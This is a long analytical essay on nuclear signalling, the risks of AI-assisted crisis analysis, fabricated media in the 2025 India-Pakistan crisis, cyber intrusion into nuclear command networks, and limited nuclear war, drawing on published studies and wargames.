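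A signal that puts less at risk for the sender can also be less likely to escalate a crisis. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. He would have found that much harder to say if a crew had died. Because losing a drone creates less pressure to retaliate, drones would make a poor substitute for the American troops who served as a tripwire in Western Europe.

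States can make up for some of the lost cost. Quek describes instalment costs, which a state commits itself to paying over time, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. If drones cost 10 a week and the opponent gives way only after three weeks, the total is 30 and a bluffer has no reason to start. But some crises last only days, so these costs may not have time to build up. Slantchev's argument suggests that cheap drones can also make a threat more believable if they make a war easier to win, because the state that owns them then has more reason to fight. Other capabilities, such as a hidden way into an opponent's network, make poor signals whatever they cost, because revealing them ruins them.

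### Russia's "special combat duty"

Nuclear alerts are among the most ambiguous signals. Moving a missile launcher from its garage into the forest makes it harder to destroy, which shows that the state is ready to retaliate, but it may also be a step towards firing first. Submarines leaving port are ambiguous in the same way. An opponent sees the same movement whether the state wants to impress it, protect its own weapons or attack.

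On 24 February 2022, as Russian troops invaded Ukraine, Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen. Three days later he ordered Russia's deterrence forces into a "special regime of combat duty". He cited unfriendly economic actions and aggressive statements by NATO leaders (Bugos, 2022, *Putin Orders Russian Nuclear Weapons on Higher Alert*). Minic (2025), in *Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Put to the Test by the War in Ukraine*, notes that the order came hours after Western governments decided to cut several Russian banks off from the SWIFT payment network and freeze Russian assets. Russian doctrine did not recognise economic measures as grounds for nuclear deterrence.

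Western experts were unsure what the order meant. According to Good Authority's *Here's what high combat alert for Russia's nuclear forces means*, the phrase matched no known Russian alert level. Minic cites a 2024 article in a Russian military journal that treats the regime as the highest form of readiness in the missile forces, but it appeared more than two years after the order and may reflect later usage by officers. In Defense One's *What Just Happened With Putin's Nuclear Forces?* (2022), Pavel Podvig guessed that the order had enabled the command system to transmit a launch order, which it normally can't do. James Acton thought Putin's order probably applied only to selected people and units. He listed other steps that might precede nuclear use, such as taking warheads for shorter-range weapons out of storage or dispersing mobile missiles.

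Russia soon dispersed some mobile missiles. PIR Center's *Special Mode Of Combat Duty* (2022) reports that on 1 March crews hid Yars launchers in forests near Irkutsk to practise covert deployment, while submarines exercised in the Barents Sea. The Defence Ministry had said that the missile forces and two fleets were on enhanced readiness. Marine Corps Times' *No changes coming to US nuclear posture after Russian threat* (2022) recounts that American officials nevertheless reported no "noticeable muscle movements" and interpreted Russia's order as bluster. Washington left its alert levels unchanged and called off a planned test of a Minuteman III missile. By the end of March, the Kremlin's spokesman was saying that nobody was thinking of using a nuclear weapon.

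The order's effect is hard to judge. Many people took it as a warning to NATO to stay out of the war, according to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, and NATO did stay out. But Minic points out that Washington had already ruled out intervening. The order did not prevent sanctions, though Russia's nuclear threats did slow Western aid to Ukraine. Acton doubted that Putin knew what he wanted the West to do. The order did not meet the separation condition, because it moved few forces and a bluffer could easily have given it. American officials therefore had good reason to pay more attention to the forces than to the announcement.

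### When software reads the signals

Software might have helped in 2022 by comparing the Irkutsk deployment with years of earlier exercises in seconds. *Emerging Technologies* suggests that machine learning could help leaders pick out signals from the noise of a crisis, but warns that there are very few nuclear crises to learn from.

Software trained on peacetime records can greatly overestimate the chance that an opponent is preparing to strike when it disperses its launchers in a crisis. As an invented example, suppose analysts put that chance at 2% before any launchers move, and expect launchers to disperse in 90% of cases where a strike is being prepared. If launchers disperse on 5% of days in the peacetime records, the software will raise its estimate to 27% when they move. But in a crisis, a government that only wants to impress its opponent or protect its weapons might disperse launchers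 60% of the time, and the right estimate would then be 3%. The same problem would affect any program trained on data from many quiet days and few crises.

Restraint is harder to detect than activity. A satellite registers a missile test, but it has nothing to register when the United States cancels one. To detect the cancellation, a program would need a record of what the United States had planned and a rule for treating a missing event as information. A language model could pick up the public announcement, though this would mean relying on words again. Software that ranks reports by how threatening they look would put a cancelled test near the bottom of the list, where a busy officer might never reach it. These problems are avoidable, but only if designers deliberately address them. A program built to track normal levels of activity, for example, might detect that an opponent's bombers had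 flown less than usual, which a tired analyst could easily miss.

An opponent may also struggle to tell a malfunction from an order. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile carried no warhead, and Pakistan protested but did not fire back. India first blamed a technical malfunction, then dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure. If this had happened during a crisis, Pakistan would have had much more reason to think the launch was deliberate.

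Autonomous weapons add to the possible explanations for an incident. A drone might cross a border because an officer sent it, a part failed, someone interfered with its navigation, or its software reacted unexpectedly to an unfamiliar situation. Its owner may not know the cause for hours. This uncertainty weakens even signals that only a resolved state would choose to send. Suppose all resolved states, and no others, send drones across on purpose, but one in five of the others loses control of a drone that strays across. An opponent that started with a 40% estimate of resolve should then raise it to 77% after a crossing, rather than to the 100% that would be justified if drones never strayed. The uncertainty can also help a state that wants to back down, because it can blame the software. The agreement on incidents that Michael Horowitz proposes might make such explanations easier to believe.

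States will also have reason to act in ways that fool each other's models. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, describes the Russian idea of "reflexive control", which means altering the information an opponent receives so that its own reasoning leads it to the decision Russia wants. This requires understanding in detail how the opponent thinks. If a state could steal a copy of its opponent's software, it might find the software easier to study than a general.

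Suppose that preparing for war costs 30, but the opponent's program mainly scores radio traffic and truck movements, which a bluffer could imitate for 5. The signal then no longer distinguishes a state preparing for war from one that is bluffing, and the opponent may not realise it. A state preparing an attack could also keep its score low if it knew what the program measures. The obvious defence is to keep the program's workings secret, but rivals who don't know what it counts as reassuring will find it harder to reassure the people who rely on it.

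### Fabricated media in May 2025

Signals made of words and pictures are the easiest to forge, and generative AI has made them easier still. The May 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan is a test of how much this matters between nuclear powers. On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck targets in Pakistan, and the two sides exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire until a ceasefire on 10 May. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) calls the crisis their most severe military confrontation since the 1971 war.

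Khan, Raj and Khan (2025), in *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, collected 1,200 posts about the conflict from several social media platforms. The AI-generated material included:

- an image of a stadium in Rawalpindi in ruins, which one account's followers and others viewed 9.6 million times
- a video of Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets, which an Indian journalist and a news channel shared
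- a video of Pakistan's prime minister conceding defeat

Of 437 posts examined on X, only 73 carried a Community Note, a correction written by other users. Old or unrelated footage was more common than AI fakes on both sides. People passed off scenes from Gaza, clips from video games and a photograph of a 2023 naval drill as images of the new war. Major Indian channels also falsely reported a coup in Pakistan, which required no technology beyond ordinary broadcasting.

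No public evidence shows that either government made a military decision because of a fake. The two armies' directors of military operations had a hotline, which they used to agree the ceasefire. A commander who saw the spokesman's supposed confession could also check it against his own pilots' reports. The public had no such checks. In *A Live-Streamed Crisis*, Neog, who directs an Indian research institute, recalls relying on official briefings because she could not tell what was real. She also notes that official corrections were much slower than viral posts.

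Public anger could still limit what a leader can do. If people believe that their navy has destroyed Karachi's port, a ceasefire may look like giving up a victory. But McClafferty found that face-saving stories helped both governments to stop, and false reports of success may have helped too, by making it easier for each public to think its side had won.

Fabricated reports could mislead software more directly. An intelligence program gathering news during the crisis would have found several established Indian channels reporting the coup, and might have counted them as independent confirmation when they were repeating the same rumour. Fakes about nuclear weapons are more serious. On the night of 12 May, two days after the ceasefire, accounts on X circulated a forged Pakistani government letter purporting to confirm a radiation leak. If a letter like that had appeared during the fighting,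 a program might have treated it as evidence that India had hit a nuclear site.

The main nuclear signal of the crisis was genuine but still ambiguous. After Indian strikes on air bases on 10 May, Pakistani officials told journalists that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the nuclear arsenal. BBC's *How real is the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan?* (2025) called the announcement a calculated reminder of Pakistan's nuclear capability. Pakistan's foreign minister later said there had been no cause for alarm. An assessment in BusinessWorld suggested the announcement may have been an indirect request for outside mediation.

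A public statement about nuclear weapons takes almost no effort to make and would be easy to forge. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, Sood, a former Indian diplomat, writes that nuclear pressure between India and Pakistan often takes the form of rhetoric instead of higher alert levels. If so, fabricated statements are more dangerous there than between the United States and Russia, because observers have fewer force movements to check them against.

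Experts disagree about how close the crisis came to going nuclear. Matt Korda, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), said that strikes on nuclear-related sites, combined with disinformation from third parties, "risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis". According to The Tribune's *AI-driven fake content risked India-Pak N-clash* (2026), a later SIPRI paper warned that the conflict could have "easily spiralled". But Newswav's *India, Pakistan developing new nuclear weapon delivery systems* (2026) reports that SIPRI's 2026 yearbook found both sides took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional. McClafferty's 30 interviews with Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials are consistent with this. The two sides disagreed about who had started the crisis, but both thought they could control escalation and saw little reason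 to use nuclear weapons first.

The interviews are better evidence of the governments' thinking than a count of false posts, although people who came through a crisis safely may exaggerate how well they controlled it. McClafferty also thinks this confidence encouraged both sides to take greater conventional risks. Fakes could do more harm in a future crisis if leaders are equally confident but have less time to check what they are told.

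### Different ideas of deterrence

Even a genuine signal that arrives intact can mislead if the sender and the receiver have different ideas of what deterrence involves. Zatsepina argues that AI could make this problem worse:

1. Nuclear powers mean different things by deterrence.
2. Software that interprets an opponent's behaviour depends on its makers' assumptions about what that behaviour means.
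3. Software built on one state's idea of deterrence may therefore misread a state that has a different one.
4. People are less likely to catch the mistake in a fast crisis, especially if they can't see how the software reached its conclusion.

Her evidence is strongest for the first premise. The Russian word for deterrence, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". In the usual Western account, a state threatens a response and waits, whereas Russian strategists expect to act early and continuously, in peace as well as war, using nuclear and conventional forces, information and diplomacy. Minic gives examples from well before the invasion of Ukraine. In 2008 a Russian general said that Poland was exposing itself to attack by hosting American missile defences, and in 2015 Russia threatened to aim nuclear missiles at Danish warships if Denmark joined NATO's missile shield.

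A program built on the assumption that such threats were rare and deliberate steps towards war would have raised the alarm repeatedly. One trained on the record, in which nothing usually followed these threats, might have failed to flag a serious one. In the earlier calculation, the estimate after a dispersal was either 27% or 3%, depending on how often the software's makers thought a government would move its launchers for show.

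The contrast between Russia and the West is less sharp than Zatsepina suggests. She quotes a 2024 Russian policy document that calls for keeping adversaries uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation, and contrasts this with a Western preference for transparency. But the United States also refuses to disclose whether it would launch on warning.

Zatsepina supports her second and third premises mostly with examples of human error. Western analysts have assumed, for instance, that Russia hoped to exploit an American shortage of low-yield nuclear weapons, an idea that other scholars could not find in Russian military doctrine. The example shows analysts projecting their own logic onto an opponent, but it does not show that software does this more. Zatsepina makes no empirical claim about AI in Russian nuclear decisions, but she cites experts at a Russian Defence Ministry research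 centre who wrote in 2021 that AI should analyse the political and military situation to support decisions on strategic nuclear forces, with officials making the final choice.

Her evidence about the United States concerns Western strategic thought, not American software, and she discusses China mainly as a competitor in AI. China may be an important case, because the Chinese term usually translated as deterrence, *weishe*, can also cover compellence. A program that sorted Chinese statements into defensive warnings and coercive demands might draw a distinction the speakers had not made.

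The events of 2022 count somewhat against the argument. American officials did not recognise Putin's phrase, but they interpreted the order roughly correctly by watching his forces and waiting. Software could help analysts make such judgements if it assessed the same evidence under several sets of assumptions and showed where the results differed. Zatsepina objects that AI's stabilising uses depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust. That is probably true of systems that rivals would have to share, but a state could compare assumptions on its own computers without anyone's cooperation.

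It would still have to decide which assumptions to include, and knowing the opponent's doctrine better would only partly solve the problem. A program that reproduced Russian doctrine perfectly would not have predicted a nuclear alert in response to banking sanctions.

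## Cyber intrusion into nuclear command

A government that can't trust its rival's signals may try to break into the rival's networks and read its orders. It might then also be able to block or change them. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) describes an American programme called CANOPY WING, which an East German intelligence officer reportedly uncovered during the Cold War. The documents he obtained covered ways to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to send Soviet submarines false orders in computer-simulated voices.

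### Spying, disruption and deception

An intruder in a command network can spy on it, disrupt it or deceive the people who rely on it. Spying means copying information, such as the locations of mobile missiles, while the system keeps working. Disruption stops or delays the system, so that a warning or an order arrives late or not at all. Deception changes the information people see. The Stuxnet program, which the United States and Israel reportedly developed, combined disruption with deception by destroying centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant while showing the operators normal readings.

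Nuclear states expect to be spied on, but disruption of a warning system could mean that missiles are about to follow. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, explains why the victim may be unable to tell which is happening:

- Working out what a hostile program does can take longer than a crisis allows.
- Even if the program can only copy data, the intruder could use the same way in to plant something worse, until the victim finds and closes it.
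- A well-designed attack can look like a malfunction. A malfunction can also look like an attack, especially to operators who would otherwise take the blame for it.

States also have most reason to spy on each other's nuclear forces during a crisis, when the victim is readiest to believe the worst.

A government can dismiss a false missile warning once no warheads land, but no comparable event would show that its command network is free of hidden intruders. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has sabotaged the network, and its checks would find only one in five such attacks. If the checks find nothing, its estimate falls only to about 8%.

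Cyber intrusion into nuclear command can be dangerous even when a state doesn't fear losing all its weapons. Acton imagines the United States wrongly concluding that Russia is attacking the American early-warning system. American missile defences depend on that system's data, so Washington might infer that a nuclear strike was coming. American policy at the time explicitly left open a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on such systems.

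### An advantage that its owner can't reveal

Most writers on the subject worry about a victim that discovers an intrusion and fires its weapons while it still can. Gartzke and Lindsay think a victim that discovers nothing is more dangerous. Their argument has five steps:

1. Nuclear weapons deter by being seen. Knowing about a missile does little to help an opponent stop it, so the Soviet Union could parade its missiles through Red Square.
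2. A cyber capability works only while it is hidden. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery.
3. Its owner therefore can't bargain with it. A vague threat sounds like a bluff, and a detailed one tells the victim what to repair.
4. A state that has secretly penetrated its rival's command network enters a crisis knowing that the rival's weapons may not work, while the rival still relies on them.
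5. Each side expects to prevail if the other doesn't back down, so neither does.

The first step needs some qualification, because submarines and mobile missiles depend on concealment. But a state can show that it has submarines without revealing where they are.

Suppose states A and B dispute a province worth 10 to each of them. A state that yields loses 10 and the crisis ends. If neither yields, there is a 10% chance of a war in which each side would normally lose 1,000. But A has secretly broken into B's command network and expects to stop most of B's missiles from launching, which would cut A's loss in a war to 50. Even if B never yields, A loses only 5 on average by standing firm, so A stands firm.

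B doesn't know about the intrusion and thinks A would lose 100 on average by standing firm. After mobilising its army in public, B puts the chance that A will yield at 95%. Like A, B then expects to lose only 5 on average (5% of 100) by standing firm, so it also refuses to yield. In fact A won't back down, and B faces an average loss of 100. If A revealed the intrusion to make B yield, B could repair its network, and A would then face an average loss of 100 too.

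B has to be overconfident to make this mistake. It should stand firm only if it is more than 90% sure that A will yield, so it would back down if it thought there was a 15% chance that an intruder had given A a reason not to yield. General suspicion about cyber weapons could therefore make crises safer. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that such suspicion might encourage caution, but they expect states to keep underestimating how vulnerable they are.

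It doesn't necessarily help if B finds the intruder. If B can't remove it, A can openly exploit its advantage for a while, though B might fire first. A could even bluff if B wrongly believed its network was compromised. If B removes the intruder, the two sides will again agree about the balance of power, but B will trust A less.

### Would anyone rely on an untested exploit?

An exploit is a tool or method that takes advantage of a flaw in a system. A prudent leader might refuse to risk his country on one that nobody has tried. In the example, A loses the full 1,000 in a war if its exploit fails, so A should stand firm only if it is about 95% sure the exploit will work.

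An attacker would find it hard to justify that much confidence in a cyber weapon. Acton notes that attackers can't usually test such a weapon on its real target, because discovery would ruin the weapon, and that simulations are only as good as the intelligence behind them. Nuclear states probably have several command systems, and an attack might delay some of them for longer than others. Acton thinks a permanent "kill switch" is fanciful and that an attacker could hope for at most a "pause button". Lindsay, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, also stresses how hard it would be to gain covert control of a nuclear command system.

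The objection is strongest when the victim has a large arsenal. If B had only a few weapons and A would lose 150 in a war without the exploit, A would need to be only 50% sure that the exploit worked. This fits Gartzke and Lindsay's view that the most dangerous pairing is a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. They think the United States and Russia are more likely to be deterred by each other's defences, though CANOPY WING makes them less optimistic about this. The objection also assumes that leaders know how unreliable their exploits are.

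### The wargame

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a wargame to test how people would use a cyber capability against nuclear command. The 580 players, in 115 teams, took part in the United States, Argentina, Norway and Thailand, and online. About 71% were American and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, but only 16% had nuclear expertise.

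Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, an equally strong rival takes over a disputed region. In the second, the rival invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. The researchers randomly varied whether the team had an exploit that would probably cut off the rival's ability to launch, for an unknown length of time, and whether intelligence reported that the rival had the same kind of exploit against the team.

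No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9% did in the second.

| What the team was told | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Attacked the rival's nuclear command network, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has an exploit | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Both sides have one | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Only the rival has one | 28% | Just over 30% of teams without an exploit | None |
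| Neither side has one | 28% | (Included above) | None |

If the groups were about the same size, roughly six teams used nuclear weapons when only they had an exploit, and three did when both sides had one. That difference could easily be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain why every team that used nuclear weapons had an exploit.

Vulnerability mostly made teams more cautious. No team's plan linked nuclear use to fear of a cyberattack. But Schneider and colleagues report that "many" teams responded to the weakness by delegating launch authority to lower commanders or automating it. They don't say how many, so it is unclear how common this was. One team authorised its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on the command network, even if there had been no nuclear attack, and planned to tell its rival so.

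Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in cyber weapons is more dangerous than fear of them. Their game only partly supports this. They had told the teams that the exploit would probably work, so using it wasn't necessarily overconfident. The teams that had no exploit but wrote one into their plans anyway are better evidence of overconfidence. The vulnerable teams may have been cautious simply because some players thought their own weapons wouldn't launch.

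The researchers deliberately made the exploit much stronger than a real one was likely to be. Teams had about three hours for both scenarios and no live opponent to react to their moves. The game also tested only half of Gartzke and Lindsay's argument. It showed how a state might behave with a secret advantage, but the argument depends on the victim not knowing it is vulnerable, and every vulnerable team in the game knew.

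### How the shape of a network matters

The wargame took it for granted that one exploit could cut off a country's nuclear forces. In a later essay, Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that this depends on how the network is built. She distinguishes three routes to nuclear use:

- **Deliberate escalation:** a state uses nuclear weapons as part of its strategy, for example because it believes that a cyberattack has left its rival unable to retaliate.
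- **Inadvertent escalation:** a state means to fight only a conventional war, but its actions convince the rival that its nuclear forces are under attack.
- **Accidental use:** nobody decides to use nuclear weapons, but a technical failure or a misunderstood order leads to a launch.

Schneider's analysis draws on percolation theory, the mathematics of how a network breaks up as it loses points or links. A network with many small points and many routes can lose a lot of them and still work, but one that sends everything through a few hubs can fail after losing one or two.

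Suppose a launch order passes through a single relay station, and an intruder has a 30% chance of disabling it. With five separate relays, any of which can carry the order, the chance that the order fails to get through falls to about 0.2%. But if all five run the same software and one flaw disables them all, the chance is back to 30%.

Extra relays also make the system harder to control. If an intruder had a 1% chance of sending a forged order through any one relay, five relays would raise the chance of a forgery to almost 5%. A state wants very few people and places to be able to order a launch, but this central control makes the system less resilient because each of them becomes a more valuable target. In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, Schneider suggests keeping the number of command posts small while giving them several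 different ways to communicate.

Her essay predicts which danger each kind of network makes most likely. It also considers whether the network serves conventional forces as well:

| | A few large hubs | Many small points and routes |
|---|---|---|
| Also serves conventional forces | Inadvertent escalation | Accidental use |
| Nuclear only | Deliberate escalation | Most resilient, but costly and inefficient |

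These are hypotheses, and they can't be tested against past cases because nuclear weapons have never been used after a cyberattack. Percolation theory gives more support to the claims about how networks fail than to the claims about what leaders would do next. Schneider's use of the internet to illustrate resilience is also limited, because the internet copes well with random failures, whereas an intruder can choose to attack the busiest points.

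Modern warning networks have so many sensors that attacking one achieves little, but they send the data to a few centres where software analyses it. Schneider thinks that disabling such a centre would be difficult, and that corrupting its data is more likely to succeed and more dangerous.

In the interview, she recalls watching a display for signs of a North Korean attack as a young officer in South Korea in the early 2000s. When something appeared to be moving south, a more experienced colleague explained that a particular sensor tended to malfunction at that time of day. She could then distrust that sensor and still believe the others. She thinks that with today's mass of merged data, she would have to believe all of it or none of it.

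This partly conflicts with Schneider's wargame, in which doubt mostly led to restraint. An officer who believes nothing on the screen may wait. Schneider answers that a state that fears a cyberattack may already have put its forces on alert and delegated launch authority, which would leave little room for error. She also worries that AI systems sound so confident that officers might trust corrupted data they should doubt.

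### AI and the race to find flaws

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. This helps intruders, but it also helps owners fix the flaws first. Hurried repairs are risky because a patch can make a working system fail. For example, rushed patching could cause outages at several American banks, technology companies and an intelligence agency in the same week.

Most people would probably accept that explanation in a quiet week, but during a standoff with China the same run of failures would look much more like the start of an attack. Faster patching could therefore make a command network harder to break into while also causing more of the malfunctions that Acton fears people will misread. If each patch had a 1% chance of causing an outage, 45 patches would have a 36% chance of causing at least one.

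Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on how thoroughly defenders find and fix flaws. Suppose a command system has 50 serious flaws. Its owner uses AI to find and fix 90% of them, and a rival's AI has a 20% chance of finding each of the five that remain. The rival then has a 67% chance of finding at least one. If the owner fixes 49 of the 50, that chance falls to 20%.

To attack an old, isolated system, a rival would have to find a flaw, reach the network and know how its parts fit together. If the rival has only a 5% chance of managing the last two steps, its overall chance of success falls from 67% to about 3%. The owner already has access to the system and its code, and could find AI particularly useful for checking old programs whose authors retired long ago, although every change to a nuclear system needs careful testing.

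Defenders of these systems therefore seem likely to gain more from AI than attackers do, provided they can make repairs safely. That probably favours the United States over a country such as North Korea, which has fewer engineers and less experience of defending networks. Isolation can also make systems seem safer than they are. Acton cites three Russian experts who thought their country's strategic command systems were probably safe because they were isolated and well protected, and another who called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats to nuclear forces. Much of the old equipment is also being replaced with digital systems, and Schneider and colleagues put the cost of the American replacement programme at more than $77 billion.

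Better defences also shorten the life of a hidden exploit. An exploit with a 90% chance of surviving each month has a 28% chance of lasting a year. If AI-assisted repairs cut the monthly chance to 70%, the chance of lasting a year would fall to just over 1%. An attacker could then much less easily be 95% sure that the exploit would work in a future crisis. But an attacker who knew that it worked today would have more reason to use it before it stopped working.

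### Catalytic war

An intruder that belongs to neither side could also provoke two nuclear powers into fighting each other, which is known as catalytic war. During the Cold War, the main fear was that a small nuclear power would deliberately start a war between the superpowers. Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, acknowledges that many considered the idea unworkable, but argues that new technology has made it more plausible.

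Summarizing his argument for the Modern War Institute, James Johnson says a provocateur no longer needs a nuclear weapon, only a way to distort what leaders believe. In one of his scenarios, a group deceives two rival states at once, and each blames the other. In another, false satellite images suggest that one state's mobile missiles are moving. In a third, a faked video of generals plotting a first strike enters the supposed target's AI-assisted intelligence system. In each case, one state attacks because it thinks it is about to be attacked.

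His real example is from 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister believed the report and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The report led to nothing beyond this public warning, and Israel's defence ministry soon said the story was false.

A third party trying to provoke a nuclear war between two states would face several obstacles. Johnson concedes that attacking an early-warning system is probably beyond less sophisticated groups, though he expects AI to make such attacks easier. He also notes that the two governments might expose the deception by talking to each other. False evidence would have to hold up when checked against other sources, and the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 did not. A state would also need a strong motive, because the war could ruin its own economy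 and it could face retaliation if anyone traced the deception back to it.

Johnson's scenarios are weakest at the step from believing the lie to attacking. In the wargame, the rival had in fact invaded and was considering a nuclear strike, yet no team without an exploit used nuclear weapons.

A third party seems more likely to raise the risk of war unintentionally than deliberately. Many countries have reason to spy on American, Russian or Chinese nuclear forces. Acton warns that a state in a crisis could detect an intrusion by one of them and blame its opponent. Gartzke and Lindsay think a crisis would make attribution easier because there would be few obvious suspects, but for the same reason a state might blame its opponent for a third party's intrusion.

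Acton suggests that states reduce these risks by holding back from the riskiest cyber operations and agreeing on rules of behaviour. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that anyone could enforce a ban on intrusions that depend on secrecy, and the wargame suggests that leaders would be reluctant to give them up. A ban between governments also wouldn't bind other groups. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) advises American planners to assume that they won't be able to identify an attacker immediately, and to set up permanent teams to test the command system for weaknesses. The advice about identifying attackers is hardest to follow for a state that believes it must launch within minutes or lose its missiles.

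## Whether a war between nuclear powers can stay limited

An intrusion into a command network is only one of many things that could turn a conventional war nuclear. Escalation means an increase in a war's intensity or scope that at least one side thinks crosses an important threshold. SIPRI (2025), in a paper on military AI by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, sorts it into much the same three kinds that Schneider used for cyber operations:

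- **Deliberate:** a state that is losing might fire one nuclear weapon at an airbase to frighten its opponent into a ceasefire.
- **Inadvertent:** a state might bomb radars to protect its aircraft, and unintentionally convince the opponent that a nuclear strike is coming.
- **Accidental:** during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a bear at the perimeter of a base in Minnesota set off alerts across the region. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* recounts that an airfield in Wisconsin sounded the wrong alarm, the one for war, and that an officer noticed before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

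The categories of escalation overlap. James Johnson points out in *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that a leader might launch deliberately because of a false alarm. But each category calls for a different remedy. A threat of retaliation may discourage deliberate escalation, but it can't fix a faulty alarm, and it could make a frightened opponent more likely to misread an attack on a radar.

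### Kahn's ladder and the places to stop

In 1965 the strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs, starting with a crisis in which nobody is fighting. Keating (2026) notes in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* that limited nuclear use begins around rung 15, and that the top rung is a "spasm" in which both sides fire without thinking. Kahn wanted to show that leaders could stop at many points before the top. But a ladder suggests that both sides count the same rungs and climb them one at a time. Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official, expects modern technology to produce "wormhole escalation" instead, in which a war jumps unpredictably between levels.

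Thomas Schelling thought that a limit was most likely to hold if both sides could recognise it without discussing it. In the Korean War, the United States didn't bomb China and its opponents didn't attack American bases in Japan, even without a signed agreement. A coastline or the difference between conventional and nuclear weapons can work as such a limit. A limit of three small nuclear weapons is much weaker, because three is no more natural a place to stop than four.

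Keeping a war limited also requires leaders who can order their forces to stop fighting. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints a passage in which Schelling observes that the United States wanted a Japanese government able to order its soldiers in the Pacific to surrender. Killing the enemy's leaders or cutting their communications could therefore make a war harder to stop. Keating notes that AI could make such strikes easier, and that they might lead Kim Jong Un or Vladimir Putin to consider using nuclear weapons.

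### If deterrence fails

If Russia used one nuclear weapon against a NATO airbase, massive retaliation would be suicidal and doing nothing would reward the attack. Supporters of limited options want the US president to have a third choice, such as a single strike on a similar Russian base. They think Russia would find this threat easier to believe and so be less likely to attack. If Russia attacked anyway, the limited strike might persuade it to go no further. Strategists call this use of deterrence during a war intra-war deterrence.

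Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official, argues in *Defense Dossier* (2026) that Russia, China and North Korea have many types of nuclear weapon that the United States lacks, so they could launch attacks that it couldn't answer in kind. He cites an official American count of 2,000 non-strategic Russian weapons (those outside the long-range forces). According to a bibliography from the Center for Global Security Research (2026), Brad Roberts thinks these adversaries already have a theory of how to win a regional war. They would seize something quickly, exploit divisions among the allies, and show enough willingness to escalate that Washington would give up.

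In *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984), Robert Jervis objected that plans for limited nuclear war treat nuclear weapons like conventional ones. An army that wins a conventional battle can protect its country, but under mutual assured destruction neither side can do so, however well a limited exchange goes. The result therefore depends on which side is more willing to keep taking risks, and having more types of weapon does not make a side more willing. The historian Lawrence Freedman reviewed decades of proposals in *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy* (1981) and found no convincing account of how to fight a nuclear war without risking destruction. Both argued that nobody had shown how leaders would control a limited nuclear war or why the losing side would agree to stop, an objection that does not require proving such a war impossible.

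Suppose, with invented figures, that after each limited nuclear strike the side that was hit stops 50% of the time, replies in kind 40% of the time and launches everything 10% of the time. A first limited strike then has about a 17% chance of leading to all-out war. If the side that was hit stops only 20% of the time and replies in kind 70% of the time, with the chance of an all-out launch unchanged, the risk of all-out war rises to about 33%.

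A president with no limited options might launch everything 10% of the time and otherwise give way, while one with limited options might order a limited strike half the time and otherwise give way. Limited options would then cut the risk of all-out war from 10% to about 8% under the first set of figures, but raise it to 17% under the second. Nobody knows the real figures. Supporters would also argue that limited options make the enemy's first strike less likely, which this calculation leaves out.

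*Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear-Armed Adversaries* (Buchanan, Kearney and colleagues, 2026) describes a wargame that explored this problem. In its scenario, Russia moves into a Baltic state and later uses nuclear weapons to avoid defeat, North Korea sets off a nuclear explosion as a demonstration, and China prepares to invade Taiwan. At the first decision, half the American players escalated, mostly with conventional weapons. Players on the other side took this restraint as weakness. Later, the American players mostly chose to keep fighting at the same level. North Korea then tried to end its war, but Russia launched a campaign to take Kyiv, and China attacked American ships with a few nuclear weapons and sank an aircraft carrier.

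No course of action worked consistently better than the others, and the players knew much more about discouraging escalation than about ending a war. Because the nuclear attack was scripted, the game can't show how likely one is, but it suggests specialists still have no agreed answer to Jervis and Freedman.

The Heritage Foundation (2026) found in an AI-enabled simulation that nuclear escalation with China could stay below a large-scale exchange, but that such a war could still be long and indecisive.

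### The stability–instability paradox

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder suggested that if two states are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel freer to start a smaller one. This idea, known as the stability–instability paradox, conflicts with the premise of brinkmanship that any fighting between nuclear powers might escalate to nuclear war. A state can exploit the risk of escalation only if a border clash could really destroy both countries, and that danger should discourage both from fighting.

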